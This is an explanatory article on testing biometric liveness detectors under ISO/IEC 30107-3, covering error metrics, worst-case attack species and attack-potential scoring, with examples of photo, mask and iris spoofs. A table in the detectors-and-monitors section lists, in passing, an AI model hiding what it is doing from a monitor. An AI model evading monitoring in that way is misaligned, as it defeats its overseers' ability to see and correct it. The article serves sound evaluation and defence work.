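# Presentation attack detection standards and the testing of AI detectors against adaptive attackers

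## Liveness tests, AI detectors and attackers who adapt

Presentation attack detection (PAD), commonly called liveness detection, is the automatic detection of attempts to fool a biometric system by showing its sensor a fake or altered body trait, such as a printed face, a moulded fingerprint or a patterned contact lens. It matters most where a camera or scanner checks identity with no staff watching, as in remote banking. Methods for testing it are fairly mature. Researchers held the first international fingerprint liveness competition in 2009, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of a testing standard in 2017.

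Suppose a bank lets customers log in by holding a phone up to their face. A thief who wants one customer's account prints her portrait from social media and holds it in front of the camera. The software matches the face to hers, but a second check detects that the eyes never blink, and the login fails. The thief then finds a video in which she blinks and plays it on a tablet, but the check detects the edge of the tablet and the fingers around it. So the thief pays for a silicone mask in her likeness, which has no such edge and leaves the wearer's own blinking eyes visible.

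*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), a copy of the testing standard in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, lists photographs, videos on tablets and face masks among the known attack types. It rates printed photographs as the most likely attack because prints are cheap and headshots are easy to find online. Three-dimensional fakes take more skill and sometimes special materials.

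### The basic terms

The definitions come from the current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). Each of the thief's three attempts is a presentation attack, which means that someone presents something to the sensor to interfere with how the system is meant to work. A person who scars their own fingertips to avoid recognition is also making a presentation attack, even though they present no separate object.

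The opposite of a presentation attack is a bona fide presentation, in which a person uses the system as its policy intends, even if they do so unskilfully. A customer who holds the phone at a bad angle in a dim kitchen is still a genuine user, and a fair test has to include people like her.

An attack species is the set of all attacks that use the same production method. Silicone masks cast in the same way from the same material form one species, even if they copy different faces, and printed photographs form another. Fakes of the same species can differ in how well they work, because both the production and the copied faces vary.

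A PAD system can give each presentation a score, and its operator chooses a decision threshold, the score at which a presentation counts as an attack. The attack error rate (APCER in the standard, for attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector passes as genuine. The bona fide error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it flags as attacks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

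Letting fewer attacks through can mean flagging many more genuine images. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports tests of 82 face PAD algorithms from 45 developers, run at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For one type of attack, whose details NIST keeps secret, they set each algorithm's threshold so that it flagged 1% of genuine images. The best algorithm at that setting still missed 13% of the attacks. When they set thresholds so that only 1% of the attacks got through, the best algorithm flagged 20% of genuine images. Ngan and colleagues suggest the first setting for automated border gates, where fraud is rare and false alarms hold up the queue, and the second for access to bank accounts.

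### Why attackers change the test

Ordinary biometric accuracy testing relies on sampling. A laboratory recruits enough people who resemble the expected users, measures how often the system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, and expects similar figures from a different group. In the standard's introduction, ISO lists five ways this reasoning fails for presentation attacks, three of which apply directly to attackers who adapt.

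First, no representative sample of attacks exists. A tester can draw a sample from a population of users, but attacks have no fixed population because people keep inventing new ones. ISO's example is the fake fingerprint. Any material that can hold a ridge pattern could be used to make one, and the material's age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture can all change the result, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake from current materials alone. A proper statistical study would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates would still not apply to a new material.

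Small changes to an attack are enough to show the problem. NIST's images included people holding up a printed photograph or a tablet. When the edges of the picture and the holder's hands were in view, four algorithms missed practically none of these attacks while flagging 1% of genuine images. NIST then tested zoomed-in versions that left out the edges and hands. Ngan and colleagues found that error rates rose for every algorithm, sometimes by a lot, although the best one still missed only 0.5%. Results from the wider shots alone would not have shown this increase.

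Iris recognition researchers learned the same lesson over a longer period. According to Czajka and Bowyer (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition*, various early papers reported near-perfect detection, but the field later recognised that these results came from idealised versions of the problem. Accuracy was lower in more realistic "open set" versions, which include kinds of attack absent from the detector's training.

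The second difference is that the meaning of a result depends on the application. In ordinary testing, two systems that process the same samples can be ranked by their error rates. ISO gives an example of why this fails for attacks. In it, a laboratory tries ten species, with 100 presentations of each. System 1 detects 90% of all the attacks and System 2 detects 85%. But System 1 catches everything from nine species and nothing from the tenth, while System 2 catches 85% of each. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past System 1 every time, so System 1 is the worse choice for security. If something else keeps that species out, such as a guard who would see it, System 1 is the better choice, because System 2 misses some attacks from every species.

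Third, the subjects of a PAD test misbehave on purpose, and the test studies that misbehaviour. In an ordinary test, people make mistakes because they lack practice or guidance, and deliberate misbehaviour would make the figures almost useless. Attackers look for weaknesses to exploit, and their success depends on what they know. Czajka and Bowyer describe a 2002 test in which a team printed an iris on matte paper, cut a hole where the pupil was and put a living eye behind it. A commercial iris camera matched the print to the real eye's record. The hole helps because the real cornea behind the paper gives the camera the reflections of a live eye. A tester who did not know the trick might have reported a lower error rate for paper irises, in a report that looked just as sound.

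Online identity checks give attackers ample opportunity for this kind of learning because, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out, they can try repeatedly, in private and at little cost.

According to ISO, an attack error rate above zero proves that a species can succeed, but not much more. The rate might rise with practice, and other testers or laboratories might get different rates.

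The other two differences are more practical. Many PAD systems use extra sensors, so testers often cannot replay stored data through them as they would with a matching algorithm. Fakes can also yield better samples than real bodies do, so ISO considers it valid, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always uses the best quality available.

### Impostors and concealers

The standard calls the thief at the bank a biometric impostor, someone who wants the system to recognise them as another person. The target is usually a particular customer, though in some systems any enrolled person will do. The other type of attacker is the biometric concealer, such as a gambler banned from a casino or a traveller on a watchlist, who wants the system not to recognise them at all.

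An impostor's fake has to pass the PAD check and the image quality check, and then match the victim's stored record. A concealer has to pass the same two checks but needs the match to fail, which is often easier. Czajka and Bowyer note that eye drops that widen the pupil could be enough against simple iris systems. But if the disguise is so heavy that the system cannot extract any features, it may require another attempt or start an exception procedure, both of which the standard treats as bad outcomes for the attacker.

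A failed match can therefore be a success or a failure for the system, depending on who caused it. It stops a thief whose mask was meant to match a bank customer's record, but it lets a wanted man through if he wore the mask to avoid matching his own record on a watchlist. The standard therefore requires every test report to state which type of attacker the evaluators had in mind.

Some attackers don't fit either type well. Czajka and Bowyer describe a person who enrols an identity that belongs to nobody, for later use. With some iris cameras, holding the device upside down was enough to create such an identity.

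Detectors also perform differently on the two tasks. NIST tested all 82 algorithms in its study on impersonation and 27 of them also on evasion, its word for concealment. On the same images of flexible silicone masks, with 1% of genuine images wrongly flagged, the best impersonation detector missed none and the best evasion detector missed 5%. This comparison is a little unfair because fewer algorithms were tested on evasion, but Ngan and colleagues saw the same general pattern across attack types.

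### Who writes and runs the tests

No single body certifies liveness detection. The ISO/IEC 30107 series defines the shared vocabulary, error measures and rules for reporting tests. It covers only attacks at the sensor, not injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds false data into the system at a point after the camera.

Biometric evaluators take a stricter approach from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. They first check that the detector works acceptably, then try to break it with attacks up to an agreed level of effort. As a basic rule, the product fails if even one attack within that level succeeds and can be repeated.

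NIST, a US government measurement institute, tests developers' algorithms on stored images that the developers never see. Its 2023 study used about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. All the algorithms were "passive", meaning they judge a picture or video as it stands. "Active" systems ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests systems by having paid volunteers use them under realistic conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 people taken with three models of smartphone. It measured only false flags on genuine users. Seven of the nine systems kept these below 3% on every phone in office lighting, but only one did in low light. A separate DHS exercise, the Remote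 Identity Validation Rally, also tested attacks. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of its twelve passive systems kept false flags within the department's limit, but only one kept missed attacks within the limit.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login technology, writes requirements for biometric products and certifies those that meet them. Under its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), FIDO-accredited laboratories do the testing. One certification programme covers the biometric components of login devices, and a newer one covers face verification for remote identity checks.

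Commercial laboratories do much of the hands-on testing, typically on a single vendor's product. One of them, iBeta (2022), describes testing a system for FIDO certification on both its resistance to attacks and its performance with ordinary users. These laboratories also test products directly against ISO/IEC 30107-3, and Biometric Update regularly reports on vendors that pass.

### Content detectors and monitors

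Two newer kinds of detector have the same structure. A content detector judges whether a person or an AI system made a piece of text, an image, a recording or a video. A monitor watches the inputs, outputs or internal activity of an AI model and flags misuse by its users or misbehaviour by the model itself. Both sort cases into genuine and not genuine, usually by comparing a score with a threshold, and both can go wrong in two directions. The biometric terms carry over like this:

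| | Liveness check | Content detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bona fide case | A customer shows her own face | A student submits an essay she wrote | A user makes an ordinary request and the model carries it out |
| Attack | A thief shows a mask of the customer | Someone passes off an AI-written essay as their own | A user disguises a harmful request, or a model hides what it is doing |
| Species | Masks of one material, cast by one method | Essays from one AI model, reworded with one tool | Requests or actions that share one method of disguise |
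| Attack error | The mask passes as a live face | The AI essay passes as human work | The harmful activity passes as ordinary |
| Bona fide error | The check locks the customer out | The detector accuses the student | The monitor flags or blocks honest use |

In each column, somebody gains when the detector is wrong and may be able to change the attack after a failure. NIST has started to account for such attackers in its tests of content detectors. In its 2026 *GenAI* evaluation of deepfake detection, the organisers alter computer-generated faces with adversarial attacks while keeping them realistic to human eyes.

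Liveness testers have had years to work out how to choose and refine attacks, how to grade the effort behind them and what a report must disclose. Would the same practices make evaluations of content detectors and monitors more honest?

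## Error rates for each kind of attack, and why the worst one counts

To calculate the error rates in a liveness report, a tester presents attacks and genuine faces or fingers to the detector and counts its decisions. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) allows a laboratory to add attack results together only if the attacks are of the same species.

Let N be the number of presentations the tester makes with one species. Let Res<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the detector classifies presentation i as an attack, and 0 if it passes it as genuine. The attack error rate for that species is

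$$\text{APCER} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Res}_i$$

If a laboratory presents silicone masks of one recipe 100 times and the detector catches 93 of the attempts, the APCER is 7%. The bona fide error rate uses the same scoring on N<sub>BF</sub> genuine presentations, where a 1 is now a mistake:

$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{1}{N_{BF}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{BF}}\text{Res}_i$$

A third formula summarises several species at once. It needs an attack potential (AP), a graded measure of the effort an attack takes. If A<sub>AP</sub> is the set of tested species at or below that level, then

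$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{s \in A_{AP}} \text{APCER}_s$$

Suppose a detector misses 1% of printed photographs, 4% of tablet videos and 30% of masks, and the masks take more effort than the other two. Its APCER is 4% at the lower level of effort and 30% at the higher one.

According to the text in Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, laboratories must report the APCER of each species and the BPCER. They "should" use the highest species APCER when judging a given attack potential, but the summary table lists this maximum as optional. A report can therefore conform without stating it, though readers can find it among the per-species rates.

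A sensor may not react to a fake at all, so the evaluator also has to decide what counts as a non-response and when to include it in the error rate. If 100 mask presentations produce 60 non-responses and 4 passes, the attack error rate is 4% with the non-responses included and 10% without them. ISO/IEC therefore require a separate non-response rate for each species.

### Reporting two errors together

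Both error rates depend on the decision threshold, so one pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve shows the rates at every threshold, with APCER on the horizontal axis and BPCER on the vertical. The closer the curve is to the bottom left corner, the better the detector.

The standard allows testers to summarise results in a single number, the BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20 is the share of bona fide presentations wrongly classified as attacks when one attack in 20, or 5%, gets through. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) also uses BPCER10, where one attack in ten gets through.

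The standard does not allow averaging APCER and BPCER. An average of 10% would not show an operator whether a detector misses 20% of attacks and flags no genuine users, or catches every attack and flags 20% of genuine users.

Academic papers report the average anyway. According to *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020), researchers proposed a "half total error rate" for comparing detectors in 2011. After 2017 most of the field switched to the ISO names but kept averaging the error rates, calling the result ACER (average classification error rate). *Cross-ethnicity Face Anti-spoofing Recognition Challenge* (2020), a paper on a competition held that year, even lists ACER among the ISO metrics.

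ACER also has more than one meaning. The competition's formula pools all attacks before averaging, while *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) averages the BPCER with the APCER of the worst species. An ACER of 8% can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. The formula in *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) also pools all attacks, but this matters less because every fake is a wax figure.

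Tests of a whole system, including the step that matches a face to a stored record, raise a similar problem. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of one species' attacks that the system accepts. A developer can reduce it to zero by making the matching threshold so strict that the system also rejects most genuine users. In the standard's example, a system with a strict threshold accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users. With a looser threshold, it rejects only 1% of them but accepts 41% of the attacks.

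The 2023 edition added a measure that counts both errors, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). At a threshold τ,

$$\text{RIAPAR}(\tau) = \text{IAPAR}(\tau) + \text{FRR}(\tau)$$

where FRR, the false reject rate, is the share of genuine users whom the system turns away. The two settings above score 65% and 42%. In another illustration, with a well-chosen threshold, 3% of attacks succeed and the system rejects 4% of genuine users, which gives 7%.

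Like an average, a sum can hide which error rate is high. Rathgeb and colleagues used an earlier form of RIAPAR that gives the same sum to test a commercial face recognition system against attackers made up to look like someone else. At the strictest setting they list, no attacks succeeded and the system wrongly rejected 6.3% of genuine comparisons. At a much looser setting, 6.3% of attacks succeeded and the system rejected almost no genuine comparisons. The RIAPAR was 6.3% in both cases. ISO/IEC reduce this problem by requiring IAPAR and FRR in the same report.

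### The average and the maximum

ISO gives an example of two systems tested on ten species of attack. System 1 misses every attack from the tenth species and none from the others, while System 2 misses 15% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the lower average error rate, 10% compared with 15%, but its highest error rate for any one species is 100%, compared with 15% for System 2.

The average is the right figure if attackers use the ten species equally often. Let q be the share of attacks that use the tenth species. System 1 misses that share of all attacks, while System 2 misses 15% regardless of q. System 1 therefore misses fewer attacks than System 2 when all species are equally common and q is 10%, but more once q exceeds 15%.

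The laboratory sets q in a pooled test result when it decides how many presentations of each species to make. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested a new iris detector on 50,612 attack images of eight kinds in *Diff-IrisPAD*. Their headline result is an ACER of 30.52%, although they note that ISO had deprecated this metric by 2017. The attack error rates range from 0.98% for one group of artefacts to 82.33% for contact lenses and 82.73% for computer-generated irises. Kinds with more images count for more in the overall attack error rate, which is 49.84%. It would be about 37% if every kind counted equally.

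Real detectors can be as uneven as System 1. Sharma and colleagues trained five conventional detector designs on every kind of attack except one, then tested them on the kind left out. The detectors missed between 96% and 99% of attacks when that kind was contact lenses, but the worst of them missed only 7.3% when it was a category combining prints and electronic displays.

The two versions of ACER would rank ISO's systems in opposite orders. Suppose both systems wrongly flag 5% of genuine users. If ACER is calculated from pooled attacks, it is 7.5% for System 1 and 10% for System 2. If it is calculated from the worst species alone, it is 52.5% for System 1 and still 10% for System 2.

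The maximum also depends on how the laboratory defines a species. If it merged System 1's tenth species with one of the other nine and called them "masks", the maximum would drop from 100% to 50%. Splitting a species into finer groups can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a tester who wants a low figure has a reason to use broad categories. The standard limits this by defining a species as one production method, but testers must still judge what counts as the same method.

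Averaging the error rate makes sense for genuine users because they don't choose their faces to exploit the detector. If the test group resembles the real customers, an operator can use the average to estimate how many of them will need the help desk. But the detector may still flag some groups far more often than the average.

### Do attackers behave as the maximum assumes?

The argument for the maximum is that attackers can find the weak species, can afford it, and will use it repeatedly. That species then makes up most of the attacks, so its error rate is roughly what the operator will face. Google gave a version of this reasoning in 2018, when it introduced new metrics for phone unlocking. It wrote that the usual accuracy figures describe performance on random inputs and give little idea of how well a system withstands someone trying to beat it (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

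*Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* (Khodabakhsh and Akhtar, 2021) assumes that attackers learn how often a detector catches each species, through trial and error and from one another. This is plausible for well-known methods. Android's guide for phone makers, *Measure biometric unlock security*, notes that people have already fooled most biometric types in use and that their methods are public.

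ISO/IEC accept that some attackers know less than the laboratory. Those who pick a fake at random, or because it is easy to make, will succeed less often than the maximum rate. But even a few informed attackers can make System 1 worse than System 2. Suppose a share s of attackers know to use the tenth species and the rest choose evenly among all ten. System 1 then misses s + 0.1(1 − s) of the attacks, which exceeds System 2's 15% once s is above 5.6%, or one attacker in 18.

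An uninformed attacker can also learn by trying each of the ten species once, in random order. Within three tries, this attacker has a 30% chance of getting past System 1 and a 39% chance of getting past System 2, so System 1 is safer if it locks people out early. By the seventh try, System 1 is slightly less safe, with a 70% chance of being beaten compared with 68% for System 2. By the tenth, the attacker has certainly beaten System 1 and knows a method that works on it every time.

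**Affording it.** Khodabakhsh and Akhtar write an attacker's expected gain from a species as

$$u = r(1-p) - c_f\,p - c$$

where r is the reward for success, p the probability that the detector catches the attack, c<sub>f</sub> the cost of failure and c the cost of the attack itself. Say that a bank account holds €1,000 and a failed attempt costs the thief €100. A €1 photograph that the detector catches 95% of the time loses €46 on average. A mask that it catches 60% of the time brings in €340 before the cost of the mask, so it pays at €300 but not at €500. If the account holds €10,000, even the €500 mask earns €3,440 on average, compared with €404 for the photograph.

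The premise is therefore safest for valuable targets, where the cost of the fake hardly matters. For a small prize, the species the detector misses most often may cost more to make than the attack would gain. ISO's formula accounts for this by taking the maximum only over species up to a stated attack potential. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar set the cost of every attack within the attacker's budget to zero. They call this the worst case, and expect cheap attacks to be more common in practice.

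**Repeating it.** If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Small error rates grow quickly:

| Attack error rate per try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

Limits on attempts therefore matter as much as the error rate. Under Android's rules for the two weaker of its three security classes, a phone must require a PIN, pattern or password after three incorrect attempts or four idle hours. A 2017 entry in the change log of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) limits the number of attempts to five.

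Android also compromises between the average and the maximum. Its strongest class allows at most 7% of spoofs to succeed across all species together and at most 40% for any single species, though it strongly recommends 7% for each species too. It also sets separate limits for two levels of attack. System 1 would fail because of its tenth species. But a phone that stopped nine species completely and let 40% of the tenth through would have an average of 4%. If it met the limits for the two levels, it could qualify for the strongest class, even though a thief who knew how to make the tenth species would succeed on two tries out of five.

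Real attempts are often not independent. If one mask in 20 works every time and the others never do, the species has an error rate of 5%, but an attacker with the working mask always gets in, and one with any other mask never does, even after ten tries. ISO/IEC call the working mask a "golden fake" and warn that an evaluator may build one even after a product has passed its ordinary performance test. Using the maximum APCER across species accounts for an attacker who chooses the best species, but that attacker can also choose the best mask within it, and the APCER of a species is still an average over its masks.

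Repeated attacks can also help the defender, who may notice them and retrain the detector. But a missed attack raises no alarm, so the operator has to find out about it some other way, such as from a customer's complaint about an emptied account. The operator must also have kept the image to learn anything from the attack.

The argument also holds only if nothing else, such as a guard, keeps the weak species out. So the maximum should cover the species that an attacker could use in the actual setting. A laboratory testing a product for unknown customers can't know which species those are, but if it reports a separate rate for each species, every customer can work out their own maximum.

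### A detector built for rational attackers

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar also built a detector to do as well as possible on its worst species. They treat detection as a game in which the defender first chooses a detector, and the attacker then picks the species it catches least often. Lowering the average error is the wrong goal in this game, because improvement on easy species doesn't help against the species the attacker picks.

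The system has two parts. The first learns only from genuine faces. It estimates how probable each pixel is given the pixels before it, and treats a face with many improbable pixels as suspicious. The second part also learns from known attacks, and its training gives the most weight to the hardest examples. A formula combines the two scores so that strong evidence of an attack from either part is enough to flag the face.

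The main test used 660 genuine videos and 966 attack videos of 13 species, including masks, makeup, printed photographs and paper glasses. For each species, the researchers found each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the point on the DET curve where the two kinds of error are equally common. They scored each detector by its highest equal error rate for any species.

When the detector had seen all the species in training, its worst equal error rate was 8.5%. Even without the part that learns only from genuine faces, the rate was 9.7%, 37% lower than the best earlier detector's. Yet other detectors did better on most species, so counting how many species each detector handled best would not have shown the improvement.

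The researchers then left each species out of training in turn, to imitate an unknown attack. The worst equal error rate rose to 27.8%. For five earlier detectors, the worst rate ranged from 28.5% to 72.3%, and three of them did no better than chance on their worst species. The detector with the 72.3% rate, which was for makeup, had an equal error rate of 4% on one of the paper attacks.

These results are stronger evidence for reporting the maximum error rate than for the new detector. The detector leads its best rival by 0.7 percentage points, but only 65 genuine videos were left for testing, so each one accounts for 1.5 points. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar call an error rate of 27.8% far from acceptable. Adding five examples of a new species to the training data lowered the worst error rate of the system's second part from 33.5% to 18.3%.

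They also tested the system on four methods of making deepfake videos. Its worst equal error rate on a method left out of training was 2.5%. However, the videos were uncompressed, and the researchers attributed the low error rates to how easy it is to spot manipulation in uncompressed video.

Even this paper reports ACER alongside its main measure, and its results show why that is a bad idea. For unknown attacks, the worst ACER is 25.5% with one of the two error rates fixed at 5%, so the other must be 46%. The paper swaps the definitions of APCER and BPCER, so a reader can't tell whether the detector flags 46% of genuine videos or misses 46% of attacks.

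### What 100 trials can show

Suppose a laboratory presents one species 100 times and the detector catches every attempt. The measured error rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n trials without an error. By this rule, showing that a species succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without an error. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records the addition of a rule-of-three table for false accept rates, which concern ordinary matching errors.

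Pooling trials across species makes a result with no misses look stronger than it is. If a detector misses nothing in 100 trials of each of ten species, the rule of three applied to all 1,000 trials gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. That limit holds for an even mix of the ten species. For any single species, including the one the detector misses most often, the limit is still 3%, because only 100 of the trials used it. ISO/IEC note that the number of presentations a test needs grows in proportion to the number of species.

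The calculation also assumes independent trials. If the laboratory made ten masks and used each ten times, and success depends entirely on the mask, it has run only ten independent trials. If all ten masks fail, up to 26% of masks made this way could still work. More presentations of the same ten masks would not lower this limit.

Android's minimum test is similar, with at least ten enrolled faces and ten attempts on each. The guide recommends more attempts, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, so that a measured rate of 7% means a true rate between 2% and 12%. By its estimate this takes 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours for ten people at 30 seconds an attempt. This estimate is conservative because the usual formula gives 385 for an error rate of 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. With the same number of independent attempts and an error rate near 7%, the margin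 would be about half as wide.

Choosing the maximum after the test biases the result upward. If ten species each have a true rate of exactly 5% and are tested 100 times each, the highest measured rate will average about 8.6% by chance. With only 20 trials each, it will average about 13%. The maximum is also likely to rise as a laboratory tests more species, so more thorough testing can make a product look worse.

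The remedy is to find the worst species with one set of trials and measure its error rate with another. Android's test procedure does this for the position of the fake. Testers first move the fake around the phone in ten-degree steps to find the angle that unlocks it most reliably, then count successes at that angle in new attempts. A laboratory could retest its worst few species in the same way and print the number of trials next to each rate.

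Untested species can make the measured maximum too low, and this error can be much larger than the inflation from chance. Chance raises the maximum by a few points in these examples, while the previously unknown contact lenses in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were almost undetectable. ISO/IEC state that a measured rate gives no information about untested attacks, yet they recommend the maximum partly because attackers may use such attacks. These positions are compatible if the maximum is treated as a lower bound on the true worst case, which, apart from sampling error, it is. The true worst case may be far worse.

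How close the floor is to the true error rate depends on which attacks the laboratory chose and how well it carried them out. The formulas do not help with either. In comments to NIST in 2023, the Biometrics Security iTC, a technical community that works on biometric evaluation under the Common Criteria, complained that the metrics clause of the 2017 edition mainly defines what to report and gives little information on how to test.

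## Attack potential as a measure of the attacker's effort

Before a laboratory can state a detector's worst error rate at a given attack potential, it has to decide how much effort each attack takes. Security evaluators rate the attack on several factors, such as the time and skill it required, look up the points for each rating and add them up. A higher total means a more demanding attack. A product reaches a given level if it resists every attack the evaluators can mount below a certain total.

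The method comes from general computer security. ISO/IEC 18045, the Common Evaluation Methodology, describes how Common Criteria evaluators should examine any IT product. It scores an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how easily the attacker can access the product) and equipment. *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a presentation, reproduces a version of its point table. An attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, and one that takes more than six months scores 19. A layman scores 0 for expertise and an expert scores 6. The presentation also notes that the general method lacks guidelines on what makes someone "proficient" or "expert" at attacking a biometric system, and on which equipment counts as "standard".

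Several groups have worked on rating attack potential for biometric systems. The German Federal Office for Information Security wrote a guideline for evaluating fingerprint liveness checks, which became the basis for the ISO/IEC 19989 series on the security evaluation of biometric systems. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2020) has a clause on rating attack potential and an annex of worked examples. BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing), a four-year project that the European Union funded from 2012, proposed its own factors for biometric attacks. The Biometrics Security iTC (BIO-iTC) then drew on BEAT and the ISO work for a scheme covering biometric unlocking of phones and computers. Vendors still seek certification under these rules. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, reports a certification that covers ISO/IEC 19989-3.

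### Finding an attack and repeating it

The original method gives each attack one score. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a BEAT report by Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014), explains that this works badly for biometrics because one score cannot describe both the effort of developing an attack and the effort of repeating it. Discovering which material fools a fingerprint sensor may take months of research, but once the attack is public, others can copy it in an afternoon.

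BEAT took its solution from smart card evaluation, which scores two phases of an attack. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds against the product. It can produce a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of following that script against a real target, which a different person may do. For a fake fingerprint, identification includes the search for a "golden fake" that beats the sensor almost every time. Exploitation then means making another such fake from a new victim's print.

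BIO-iTC's *SD BIO v1.1* assigns points to both phases:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, longer 8 | Up to a day 0, a week 2, two weeks 4, a month 8, longer 16 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4, multiple experts 8 | Layman 0, proficient 4, expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 8 | Not scored |
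| Access to the product | Easy 0, moderate 2, difficult 4 | Easy 0, moderate 4, difficult 8 |
| Access to the victim's trait | Not scored | Without notice 0, non-cooperative 2, cooperative 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 2, bespoke 4 | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 8 |

The expertise levels depend on how much the attacker has to invent. A layman can follow a published recipe with easily bought materials. A proficient attacker adapts a known attack, for instance by choosing an unpublished material that gets past a liveness check. An expert devises a new kind of attack. "Multiple experts" means specialists from different fields, such as electronics and cryptanalysis, so a team of only biometrics specialists does not count.

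Knowledge of the product ranges from what is on the manufacturer's website to secrets that only a few employees hold. Evaluators score this knowledge only for finding the attack, because the script tells anyone repeating the attack what they need to know.

Access to the product also means something different in each phase. An attacker looking for a method wants a copy of the product to practise on, which is easy to get if the product is a phone sold in shops and difficult if it is a border gate. An attacker repeating the method has to deal with the real installation, which may have a guard, a limit on attempts or an alarm that goes off after many failures.

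The last factor specific to biometrics is access to the victim's trait. Common Criteria evaluators normally assume that the attacker already has a good image of the trait and judge only how hard it is to make and present a fake. BIO-iTC added the factor so that buyers can compare different biometrics. An attacker can copy a face from the internet or lift a fingerprint from a glass without the victim noticing. An image of an iris or of the veins in a finger requires a special camera and a moment near the victim, and a detailed 3D scan of a face requires the victim's full cooperation. A vein scanner can therefore score better than a face camera even if their liveness checks are equally good.

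Each level that appears in both columns scores twice as many points for repeating the attack as for finding it. If an attack is trivial to repeat, even the hardest possible search for it adds only 32 points: 8 each for time, expertise and knowledge, and 4 each for access and equipment. That is below the 40 points at which the scale rates an attack as beyond its strongest rated attacker. These weights make sense for a bank or a phone maker, which has more to fear from a method that many people can copy than from one that needs a specialist every time.

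### From points to levels

ISO/IEC 30107-3, in the text at Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, names six levels of attack potential for biometrics: minimal, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high and beyond high. BIO-iTC's conversion table has no minimal level:

| Total points | Effort the attack requires | Attackers the product resists if this is the easiest attack that works |
|---|---|---|
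| Below 10 | Basic | No rating |
| 10–19 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 20–29 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 30–39 | High | Moderate |
| 40 or more | Beyond-High | High |

The last two columns are easy to misread because their names are one step apart. For example, if the easiest successful attack scores 15, it takes Enhanced-Basic effort, so the product resists only Basic attackers.

Suppose the banking app in the earlier example is free to download and locks after a few failed attempts. BIO-iTC treats this as moderate access when it scores attacks on phones, which adds 4 points. The thief can print the portrait in less than a day, without any skill, using an ordinary printer and a picture from social media. None of this adds points, so the attack scores 4 in total.

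The mask is harder to score because the thief can get one in several ways. The thief could plausibly cast it in a workshop. Finding a material and finish that work takes up to two weeks, some skill and specialised supplies. Each new mask then takes up to a week, the same skill and supplies, and a 3D scan made with the victim's cooperation. The thief could also send photographs to a professional mask maker, who delivers within two weeks. Finding the lighting and angle that work still takes some skill, but anyone can follow the instructions afterwards.

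| | Printed photo | Mask cast by the thief | Mask ordered from a maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: time | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding: expertise | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding: equipment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating: time | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeating: expertise | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Repeating: access to the app | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Repeating: access to the face | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Repeating: equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 24 | 12 |
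| Effort required | Basic | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |

Knowledge of the product and access to a practice copy add no points in any of the three cases. Tekampe and colleagues say that the lowest score should count when an attack can be carried out in several ways, so the mask scores 12 points as long as somebody sells masks made from photographs. If only masks beat the app, it resists Basic attackers, but it would resist Enhanced-Basic attackers if nobody sold such masks. Under a similar BIO-iTC rule for equipment, evaluators may not rate a machine as bespoke if an attacker could rent time on it.

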